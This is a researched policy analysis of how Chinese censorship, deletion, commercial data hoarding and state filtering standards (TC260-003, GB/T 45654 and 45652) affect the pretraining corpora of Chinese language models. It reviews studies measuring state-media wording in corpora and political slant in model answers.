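# Does Chinese internet censorship degrade the pretraining data of Chinese language models?

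## The claim, and how much Chinese text is available

Chinese language models, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, learn partly from Chinese text, and the Chinese state controls much of what people may publish in Chinese. Platforms delete posts, the state's Great Firewall blocks a large part of the foreign web, and official media supply much of the news. Some Western writers have concluded that this must make the models worse. Chinese researchers also complain of a shortage of good Chinese text, but they attribute it to cost, copyright and institutions that don't share their data.

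### What a model takes from its text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Developers gather a corpus, or collection of text, from web pages, books, papers and computer code. They split it into tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. In Chinese, a token is often one or two characters. The model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and ways of arguing, along with whatever errors and slants recur in the text. Post-training comes later, uses far less data, and shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses to discuss.

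DeepSeek's training corpora grew from about 2 trillion tokens for its first model to 8.1 trillion for the second version and 14.8 trillion for the third, according to *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”*, a policy paper on the "data bottleneck" in Chinese AI (Li, Feng and Huang, 2025). The quality of the text matters as much as the amount. A model cannot check its text against the world, so it repeats errors from the corpus in its answers, and it does badly on subjects the corpus barely covers. The supply of text is also limited in every language. The research group Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the world's public text between 2026 and 2032, as O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

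### Four routes from the censor to the corpus

Censorship removes text most directly when a platform deletes a post or closes an account, because anyone who collects web pages afterwards can't find that text. Text that people never write because they fear the consequences is also missing, and it can't be counted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that censorship software itself has fewer examples to learn from as the state suppresses more dissent. Posts from X or Facebook could fill only part of the gap, because people inside China discuss politics in a different style and vocabulary.

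Blocking affects training data less directly. The Great Firewall stops most people in China from reading foreign sites, and therefore from writing on them, but Chinese companies can still get foreign text. Li and colleagues mention that Tencent's WeLM model drew on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that developers everywhere use to build their corpora.

State text can also make up a larger share of the corpus when other writing is removed. If a corpus holds a thousand copies of one official account of an event and three surviving forum posts that contradict it, a model trained to predict the next token will mostly learn to continue the official account. Finally, Chinese rules require developers to filter the data they collect and remove material ranging from political dissent to pornography.

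These routes can damage a corpus in three ways. They can leave it with too little text, lower the quality of the text, or distort its picture of politics and history. These are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others. When a court stops publishing its rulings, the supply of text becomes smaller and poorer but not much more distorted. Large amounts of official news distort the supply while adding to it. Filtering shrinks a corpus and may distort it, but can also improve its quality, because it removes pornography as well as political text.

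### Who claims what

The economist Tyler Cowen raised the question in a January 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Will Chinese LLMs be much worse?* He granted that a developer might keep out all discussion of Tiananmen Square, but asked about other material: Chinese history in general, Japanese accounts of the war with Japan, English-language economics blogs, and John Stuart Mill on free speech. Cowen argued that censors had an easier job when they could leave old books in libraries, mostly unread, and regulate new writing. Because a language model makes new text directly from old text, he argued, the old text itself becomes a political problem. He left open whether China would end up with much worse models or its developers would "in essence anglicize most of what they learn".

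In an April 2026 opinion piece for the defence news site C4ISRNET, retired US Army colonel Joe Buccino wrote that censorship is corrupting the AI systems on which China's leaders depend. He bases his argument on model collapse, the decline that researchers have observed when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. He argues that fresh human writing is the only defence against this decline, and that machine-made text is filling the web everywhere. He concludes that Chinese models will decay sooner than Western ones because the Great Firewall cuts off the inflow of independent human reporting.

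Buccino offers no measurements, and the step about the firewall is weak because it assumes that Chinese developers train only on what Chinese users can read. But according to Li and colleagues, good Chinese text is scarce, and many Chinese developers have to rely on foreign-language datasets, open-source collections and scraped web pages. Chinese models do refuse questions about Tiananmen or answer them in official language, as Buccino's examples show, but developers can produce that behaviour in post-training whatever the corpus contained, so the examples don't establish that the pretraining data is at fault.

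The 2025 article *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*, part of which the American site Hot Air reposted, makes the claim more concretely. It gives figures for the shortage and calls it "a technological ceiling imposed by authoritarian control over information". But the causes it lists include companies guarding their data from competitors, which also happens in countries that aren't authoritarian.

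Chinese specialists agree that Chinese training data is in short supply. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*, which introduces their own datasets, that the scarcity of high-quality Chinese data often limits the performance of Chinese models. Li and colleagues blame the high cost of building datasets, an immature open-source culture and unclear ownership, which leads companies to keep the text they collect to themselves. Xiong and Liu (2026), in *人工智能与语料库协同构建中国自主知识体系*, an essay on AI and China's "autonomous knowledge system", blame unconnected data "islands" and the conflict between copyright and sharing.

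Both of these Chinese papers raise a political concern opposite to Buccino's. They warn that models which learn mostly from English will take on Western values. That concern makes sense only if a lot of foreign text already gets into Chinese models.

### Measuring the supply

The amount of Chinese text available depends heavily on what one counts. Commentators most often quote the figure in *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), by W3Techs, a firm that surveys website technology. Other estimates come from *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, and *What languages does the web speak?*, by the data company Dataprovider. For Common Crawl, Table.Media's *How China’s tech companies cope with poor data quality* (2024) gives a figure from September 2024, and Sun Maosong, a computer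 scientist at Tsinghua University, gives a slightly lower one from 2026.

| Estimate | What it counts | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs, August 2026 | websites | 1.3% | 49.5% |
| *What languages does the web speak?* | websites | about 10% | 51% |
| OBDILCI, April 2026 | pages, million most visited sites | 2.8% | 21.8% |
| OBDILCI, April 2026 | pages, whole web | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Table.Media, September 2024 | Common Crawl | 5.2% | 43.2% |
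| Sun Maosong, 2026 | Common Crawl | about 4.8% | – |

The 1.3% and 4.8% figures differ mostly because W3Techs counts sites and Common Crawl counts pages. In W3Techs's figure, a news portal with a million pages counts the same as a restaurant's home page. Common Crawl runs a language detector over each page it has captured and records the main language. If the two covered the same sites, the average Chinese site would have to contribute between three and four times as many pages as the average site in the world. That is plausible for a web where a few big portals hold much of the text. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) wrongly describes the 1.3% as a share of "global web content".

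Sampling explains much of the remaining spread. OBDILCI's two figures for Chinese differ nearly sevenfold, which it attributes to the lists of most visited sites, whose makers use traffic sources that favour European languages. Its 19% figure for the whole web is also uncertain, because it is partly an estimate. The Common Crawl share is the most useful figure for training, because developers use that archive. It also fits Li and colleagues' claim that there is about eight times as much English text as Chinese, since English makes up 43.2% of the archive and Chinese 5.2%, a ratio of 8.3.

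Neither W3Techs nor Common Crawl counts text inside apps, books and journals that aren't on the open web, or pages that disappeared before a crawler reached them. Common Crawl also stays away from sites that tell it not to crawl them and tries not to overload servers, so the biggest sites tend to be under-represented.

Epoch AI has estimated the world's stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. If 4.8% of that were Chinese, the Chinese stock would be about 14 trillion tokens, nearly as much as DeepSeek used across all languages to train its third version. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies a share of pages to a stock of tokens, and the lowest and highest shares in the table would give 4 trillion and 57 trillion. On the middle figure, Chinese developers are not short of Chinese text in absolute terms, though there is far less of it than English text.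 Yu and colleagues' complaint is about a shortage of good text.

The trend over time is hard to interpret. In 2024 the New York Times columnist Li Yuan reported in *As China’s Internet disappears, ‘we lose parts of our collective memory’* that the Chinese share of websites had fallen from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3%, citing W3Techs. The firm's *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) begins in 2015, with Chinese at 2.8%, and shows 1.1% for January 2026. In the same series, German drops from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and returns to 5.9% by 2026, and Italian falls and recovers similarly. These swings are too large to reflect real changes in the number of websites, so the survey's sample or methods must have changed. The Chinese decline looks more reliable, since most of it came before 2019 and the share never recovered. But a falling share doesn't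 show that the number of Chinese websites fell, because websites in other languages may have grown faster.

### Where the missing text went

Yuan cites absolute counts from China's internet regulator of 5.3 million websites in 2017 and 3.9 million in 2023. That is a drop of about a quarter, though her article describes it as more than a third. The counts do not distinguish between a forum that the authorities shut down and a shop that replaced its website with an account on WeChat, the messaging and publishing app.

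Yuan's column also has the best-known evidence on old pages. In May 2024 the blogger He Jiayan wrote on WeChat that nearly everything on Chinese portals, blogs, forums and social media from 1995 to 2005 had disappeared. Yuan repeated some of his searches on Baidu, China's main search engine. For roughly that period, she found no results for the Chinese name of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, or for Xi Jinping, who governed two provinces in those years. For the twelve months after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which killed more than 69,000 people, Baidu returned nine pages of about ten headlines each. Most were from central government sites or the state broadcaster, although Chinese newspapers and magazines had sent their own reporters, who did outstanding work.

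Searches of this kind measure what Baidu will show, which is less than what exists. Yuan notes that a reader who knows the journalists' names can find more, and copies of vanished pages may also survive in archives abroad. The web of 1995 to 2005 was small compared with today's, so its loss hurts the historical record far more than it reduces the token count. In the earthquake search, independent reporting no longer appeared but official reporting did, so deletion had changed the political balance of what remained as well as the amount.

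Commercial causes and censorship are hard to separate in these losses. The essay by He cited ageing platforms that closed and companies with no commercial reason to keep archives. Yuan accepts that old content is costly to keep in any country, but adds that Chinese companies also have a political incentive to let old posts disappear, because some may contain offences. Many users hide their own old posts because nationalists search them for something to denounce. Yuan's account on Weibo, a microblogging platform, was deleted in 2021, when it had more than three million followers and thousands of posts written over a decade. Cases like hers show that censorship removes text, but nobody has measured how much, and the amount lost to self-censorship may never be known.

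Court judgments are the exception because counts of them exist. *Vanishing Archives* reports that China's Supreme People's Court put 23 million rulings online in 2020 and 3 million in 2023. The state chose to publish less, and the rulings it withheld are formal, factual prose about real disputes, which is valuable for a model that has to handle Chinese law. The loss is small in volume, though. Even at 3,000 tokens per ruling, a generous guess, 20 million missing rulings come to 60 billion tokens a year, less than half a percent of the 14 trillion estimated above.

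Commercial restrictions have probably made much more text unavailable. The Next Web reports that WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share data with outside developers, who have to train on poorer sources. *Vanishing Archives* attributes this to concerns about intellectual property and competition at the platforms' owners, Tencent and ByteDance. Both companies build their own models and may be able to train on the text themselves. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens these platforms hold, so the comparison remains uncertain.

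The remaining cause is copyright and undigitised print. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a scientific corpus called Aocang, whose sources include 150 million papers, 120 million patents and 5 million scientific books (Zhao 2026, *中国科学院建科技语料“粮仓”，给AI喂“好粮”*). At 100,000 tokens a book, again a guess, the books alone would hold 500 billion tokens, about eight times the yearly shortfall in court rulings, though some may not be in Chinese. Such material is slow to obtain. Academy officials told Guangming Daily that valuable holdings remain scattered and that licensing arrangements need work (*大模型要“读懂”科学需要怎样的科技语料？*, 2026). Some publishers are also trying to keep their books out of training data. The Next Web reports that Huaxia Publishing House has printed a ban on AI training in a new translation.

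None of the Chinese accounts above names censorship as a cause, but that is only weak evidence that it isn't one. The specialists who gave them work in state universities and academies or speak to state newspapers, and blaming censorship would be risky for them. He's essay blamed mainly technology and money for the disappearance of old pages, and WeChat still removed it within about a day. The reasons the specialists do give can still be true, and anyone can see the closed platforms and the unlicensed books.

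The Chinese government is trying to address the shortage by building new datasets. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a plan for validated AI training datasets by 2028. The Next Web lists the fields covered as manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, autonomous driving and robotics. Such data could make models more useful in industry, but it would not replace lost journalism or forum debate. Sun has urged the authorities to digitise historical archives, old manuscripts, scientific literature and regional dialects, which would come closer to replacing them.

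The Cyber Security Association of China also publishes an official collection of general web text, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. Version 4.0, released in September 2026, is 120 gigabytes according to TMTPost's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026). A Chinese character normally takes three bytes, so if all of this is plain text, it contains about 40 billion characters, well under one percent of what DeepSeek used for its third version. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, sees two purposes in the collection, making models work better in Chinese and keeping ideologically suspect material out of them.

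## What Chinese rules require developers to filter out

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, sets the detailed rules on filtering training text. Developers must remove "illegal and unhealthy information", and the rules limit how much of it a corpus may contain.

### From a 2023 draft to a national standard

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and other departments issued interim measures on generative AI. The measures require providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, the measures left the assessment's process and criteria unclear.

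In October 2023, TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The draft proposed requiring developers to blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or unhealthy, and to leave out any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came out in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. It kept the 5% limit but dropped the blacklist, and extended the ban to information blocked under "policy documents", which Geopolitechs considers a vaguer category.

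A broad reading of that ban could have put much of the foreign web off limits. But neither the May 2024 draft of the national standard that replaced TC260-003 nor the final text includes it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final text in April 2025 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025). Under this standard, a foreign site that the Great Firewall blocks has to pass the same content test as any other site. This is another problem for Buccino's argument that the firewall deprives Chinese models of outside reporting.

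The same two bodies issued a companion standard on training data, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), numbered GB/T 45652-2025. It is stricter than its 2024 draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, which had no 5% limit on sources. Both standards took effect on 1 November 2025.

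### Who has to comply

The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard, which companies have no general legal duty to follow. In practice, the pressure to comply comes through filing, the procedure for registering a public AI service with the authorities. Under TC260-003, providers were to assess themselves against every provision and submit the report when they filed. Geopolitechs describes that document as legally unenforceable but widely followed, because regulators used it to judge services. GB/T 45654 also supports filing. Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft it.

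The standard applies to services offered to the public, through a chat window or a programming interface, and mainly to those that could influence public opinion. It does not cover a model that a company uses only for internal research. But if the company later builds a public chatbot on that model, the assessment covers the data used to train it.

Little is known about enforcement. Under TC260-003, a provider could do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it failed a provision, it had to explain why, and could argue that other measures achieved the same effect. It could then be assessed overall as "partially" meeting the requirements. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of GB/T 45654 that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release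 new models rapidly. The thresholds are therefore better evidence of what regulators expect than of what every corpus contains.

### The procedure, step by step

Taken together, the two standards set out this sequence:

1. Before collecting text from a source, the developer samples it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer must not collect from that source.
2. After collection, the developer samples the text again and discards the source if it exceeds the same limit.
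3. The developer filters all the remaining data with methods such as keyword lists, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and manual checks.
4. If the corpus includes foreign data, the developer combines it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion.
5. In a final assessment, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

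The figures in the last step were requirements in TC260-003. GB/T 45654 has them in an appendix marked "for reference", but they are in the main text of GB/T 45652.

The 5% limit is the rule most likely to make developers discard clean text. Suppose a forum has a million pages. If 60,000 of them (6%) contain banned content, the developer must discard the whole forum, including 940,000 clean pages. If 40,000 (4%) do, the developer removes only those and keeps the other 960,000.

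How often this happens depends on what counts as a source. Under GB/T 45654, it can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. If a developer gets the same forum as part of a large dataset in which only 2% of the pages are bad, the dataset passes and the forum loses only its 60,000 flagged pages. GB/T 45652 probably encourages developers to use such large sources, because each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and text in one language counts as one type. If every website were a source, a developer could use at most 100 Chinese-language sites, which would make ordinary web crawling impossible.

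Sampling error can also affect the result, because neither standard sets a minimum number of pages for testing a source. With a sample of 100 pages, a site where 4% of pages are bad would fail about one time in five, and a site where 6% are bad would pass about 44% of the time. A cautious company might therefore reject sites that are well under the limit, while a company short of text could choose small samples in the hope that sites over the limit will pass.

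The final assessment leaves some room for error. A corpus of a billion documents could pass the manual check with almost 40 million bad ones, as long as the sample was representative. The machine check is weaker than its 98% threshold suggests, because the developer may use the same keywords and classifiers it filtered with, which will probably miss the same material again. GB/T 45652 also contains a stricter check of 1,000 items, which requires the developer to have recorded any banned item and kept it out of training.

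Neither standard defines a "reasonable" mix of foreign and domestic data. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a Taiwanese newspaper counts as foreign even though it is in Chinese. Under the assessment in GB/T 45654, a corpus may contain no foreign data, but a developer that uses foreign data must show that it also used domestic data in the same batch. Every corpus must therefore include some text published under Chinese censorship, but there is no numerical cap on the foreign share.

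### What the filters look for

Illegal and unhealthy information covers 29 categories of risk. Nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or region. Five are commercial, including breaches of copyright and trade secrets, and seven concern harm to individuals, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The remaining eight come under violations of "socialist core values", and three of those are plainly political:

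- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability

The other five are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, "false and harmful information", and anything else the law prohibits. Officials can also apply the last two to political speech, which would make five of the 29 categories political.

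The number of categories is a poor guide to how much text each one removes. "Harming the national image" could cover almost any critical report about China. The copyright and privacy categories could exclude far more of the web than the political ones if developers applied them literally, since most web pages are under copyright and many name private people. Developers could not easily build a large web corpus that way, which suggests that they and regulators apply the categories selectively.

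The keyword lists emphasize "core values" and discrimination. GB/T 45654 recommends at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight "core values" categories and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, and developers choose how to distribute the rest. The standard sets no keyword minimums for copyright or privacy. A crude keyword filter removes a historian's account of a banned movement as well as the movement's own leaflets. GB/T 45652 calls for a list of ambiguous terms alongside the keywords, which may reduce such mistakes.

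Developers also have a reason to keep some political text. GB/T 45654 recommends testing models on questions they should answer, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model may refuse no more than 5% of these questions. It needs text on these subjects to answer well, though official text would be enough to pass.

### Spam in the vocabulary of GPT-4o

Much of what the filters remove is junk that developers anywhere would want gone. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-4o, an American model for which OpenAI apparently did not filter enough. In May 2024, days after its release, researchers examined its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which it splits text. More than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024). The longest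 means "free Japanese porn video to watch". The few that weren't spam included "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China".

To build a vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes, finds the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. A long phrase therefore becomes a token only if it occurs very often in the sample.

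Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied these tokens systematically in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Six experts labelled the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The team then trained a model to find similar tokens in other vocabularies. They counted a token as polluted if it pointed to pornography, gambling, unofficial games or video sites, or if it had no normal use.

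| Vocabulary | Developer | Polluted long tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and successors | OpenAI | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | international project | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | Alibaba | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | DeepSeek | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | Google | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0 | 0% |

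The percentage for GPT-4o is uncertain because it implies about 1,660 long Chinese tokens, while Zhang and colleagues report more than 3,500 elsewhere in the paper, which would halve the share. The raw counts, 773 and 17, avoid this problem and still differ greatly.

Chinese developers evidently removed most of the spam before they built their vocabularies, or built them from cleaner text. This doesn't show that the state's rules were responsible. Google's Gemma has only one polluted token, and no Chinese standard forced Google to clean its data. Companies have their own reasons to remove spam, because it is bad for a model. GPT-4o explained normal Chinese tokens correctly 88.0% of the time but polluted ones only 43.7%, and it often failed to repeat the polluted ones.

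A vocabulary is also only indirect evidence about training data. The sample used to build it can differ from the text used to train the model. Spammers repeat long, fixed phrases, so spam takes up a much larger share of the long tokens than of the text. The Language Log post mistakenly took the token figure to mean that spam phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model, an error that a commenter pointed out. Some developers reuse another company's vocabulary, which is then no evidence of their own filtering.

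Zhang and colleagues estimated the amount of polluted text from the order in which tokens enter a vocabulary, since common tokens tend to enter earlier. They tested the method on mC4, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese text was polluted, compared with 2.14% when they checked the tokens in the corpus itself. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one Japanese porn actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data, but only OpenAI could confirm that.

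If mC4 is typical, Chinese developers lose 2 or 3% of their raw text when they remove spam, a small loss for a cleaner corpus. The loss is larger if they delete whole pages. One news page in mC4 has an ordinary article in the middle and gambling spam at the top and bottom, with one phrase repeated 67 times. A line-by-line filter can keep the article. The study did not cover political text, so it can't show how much of it Chinese developers removed.

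### What filtering costs a model

In *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment outside China, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out biology text that could help someone make weapons. The models knew much less about that subject, but the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. If political filtering works the same way, a model could be ignorant about Tiananmen without being worse at mathematics or programming.

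The comparison has limits, because weapons-related biology is a narrow subject and few other subjects depend on it. Journalism, law, economics and literature often discuss politics, so a filter aimed at politics removes more of the surrounding text. The 5% rule could make this worse. If one page in ten of a Chinese-language newspaper abroad criticises the Communist Party, a developer who treats the paper as a single source must discard its sports and business pages too. The likely result is a model with weaker knowledge of Chinese society, trained on fewer independent sources for every subject the paper covers.

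Broader filtering can measurably reduce a model's performance. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on differently filtered text. Filtering out low-quality text improved performance on most tasks, even though it left less data. Filtering out toxic text, such as insults and obscenity, made the models less likely to produce it but also reduced their general performance. The Chinese rules combine both kinds of filtering, so their net effect on ability could be positive or negative. The models were small by today's standards, and none of the experiments removed political text in Chinese.

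Filtering can even make unwanted output harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Models trained on some toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly, and the researchers could then suppress it with less damage to other abilities. Similarly, a company that must stop its chatbot from criticising the Party might find this easier if the model has learned to recognise such criticism. Leaving some political text in the corpus and training the model not to repeat it could then work better than filtering it out, as long as the corpus still passes the assessment.

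*Deep Ignorance* also suggests a way to find out which choice a company made. The filtered models resisted learning the missing subject even when researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens about it. So if a developer kept the Tiananmen crackdown out of the pretraining data, a little extra training that only stops the model from refusing questions should not bring out the facts.

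## Whether the text is politically distorted, and what the models still know

Nobody knows how much Chinese text deletion and self-censorship have removed, but researchers can measure the political slant of what remains.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Before the first popular chatbots, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared two sets of word embeddings in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. One set came from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, and the other from Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that the search company Baidu runs under Chinese censorship.

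Baidu Baike reviews edits before publishing them, makes editors register under their real names, and accepts only state media as sources on sensitive subjects such as national leaders. It has no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages on the protest movement and one of its leaders, they got an error message. Developers still had good reason to train on Baidu Baike, which in 2019 had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia.

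Yang and Roberts measured slant by taking each political word's average closeness to favourable words, such as "stability" and "prosperity", and subtracting its average closeness to unfavourable words, such as "chaos" and "decline". Words for freedom scored 0.62 standard deviations lower in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones, and words for democracy scored 0.50 lower. Words for the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. When they used general words of praise and blame instead of the first favourable and unfavourable words, the gap for freedom disappeared, but the gaps for democracy and the Party remained.

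For dissidents, Baidu Baike's embeddings were more negative than Wikipedia's on one list and more positive on the other. Yang and Roberts think that Baidu Baike contained too little about these people for the embeddings to form clear associations. If so, censorship limited the information about dissidents in the corpus more than it biased that information against them.

Yang and Roberts also used the embeddings in programs that judged whether news headlines were positive or negative. The best program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so the censored text did not make it less accurate overall, but the mistakes differed. One program marked a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative with Baidu Baike's embeddings and positive with Wikipedia's. Human readers also marked it as positive.

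Yang and Roberts could not separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the encyclopedias, such as who edits them. Embeddings are also far simpler than today's language models, which learn from many sources.

### State news in web text

Five years later, a larger team that included Yang and Roberts looked for state-coordinated media in the kind of corpus used to train modern models (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*). The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles that researchers had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. It then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl that contains 189.5 million Chinese documents.

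They split every document into runs of five consecutive words, scored the overlap between two documents' runs from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.2 or above as a match. Two documents of equal length with no repetition score 0.2 when they share a fifth of their five-word runs, far more than chance would produce.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Documents about football or the weather matched at about that rate, but those naming political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.28% to 23.98%. According to the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the highest rate was for documents about plenums, the full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Most reports of a plenum probably quote its official communiqué, so part of that rate reflects the subject itself. In mC4, one of the corpora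 that make up CulturaX, 2.1% of Chinese documents matched, which is about the share of spam that Zhang and colleagues found in mC4's Chinese text.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, which had presumably copied or quoted the official wording. A developer therefore couldn't remove state news by blocking official websites.

In the best-known comparison by Waight and colleagues, documents matching state wording were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This overstates the difference because it counts state wording on any site but Wikipedia's wording only on Wikipedia itself. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12. Adding a full copy of Wikipedia to the corpus would reduce it further.

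However, the 1.64% figure leaves out much of the state's influence. It covers two collections of articles and can't include stories that editors dropped or journalists chose not to write.

American companies don't publish their corpora, so the team looked for traces of state text in the models. They gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The models had probably seen the state phrases many times in training.

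### From the corpus to the answers

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, date and length
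- random CulturaX documents that did not match state-coordinated media

The second kind shows whether scripted wording has more effect than ordinary Chinese news about the same events. The third shows the effect of Chinese web text in general. All versions then received the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than that of the original model, which had received only the post-training. If the extra text made no difference, the new answers would be judged more favourable about half the time.

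After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and random web documents also made answers more favourable, but less strongly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 random web documents. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

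The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, and a slight change of tone could be enough to count. The experiment also gave state text much more weight than it would have in normal training. The model was trained on the scripted articles last, when they have the most influence, and had little other Chinese text to balance them. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train models.

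They therefore looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking each question in both Chinese and English. A model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so those answers should be more favourable to the government. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into the same language to hide which prompt each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

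With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. The pattern also held for questions from real users. These audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated the main comparison with newer models on a companion website.

The audits can't prove that state media caused the difference, because people writing in Chinese may think better of their government than people writing in English, even without being told to. A comparison of 37 other countries makes the state's role more likely. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues have no commercial model trained without state-influenced text to compare with, so they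 rest their case on all the results together.

All of these tests measure political slant rather than skill in subjects such as mathematics, programming or medicine, so the study provides strong evidence of distortion but almost none about general ability.

### The same question in two scripts

Comparing Chinese with English mixes political differences with those of language and culture. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tried to avoid this by comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script, but a model processes the two versions as different characters and may associate them with different parts of its training text.

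The researchers asked seven American models to describe more than a thousand politically sensitive or censored subjects, and 491 neutral nouns as a control. In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its Traditional Chinese answer described surveillance, camps and genocide.

The overall results were less clear than that example. Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but it varied with the measure. For one measure, they trained a classifier to tell Baidu Baike's text from Wikipedia's. By that measure, with Chinese prompts, four of the seven models gave significantly more censored-looking answers in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones, while the two Claude models showed the reverse. They also counted any significant difference in refusals as possible evidence,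 although the models together refused more often in Traditional characters.

Some models also differed between the scripts on the neutral nouns, which censorship can hardly explain. Five of the seven models still showed evidence of bias when prompted in Chinese, even after excluding refusals and every result that also appeared with those nouns. This adds modest support to the findings of Waight and colleagues.

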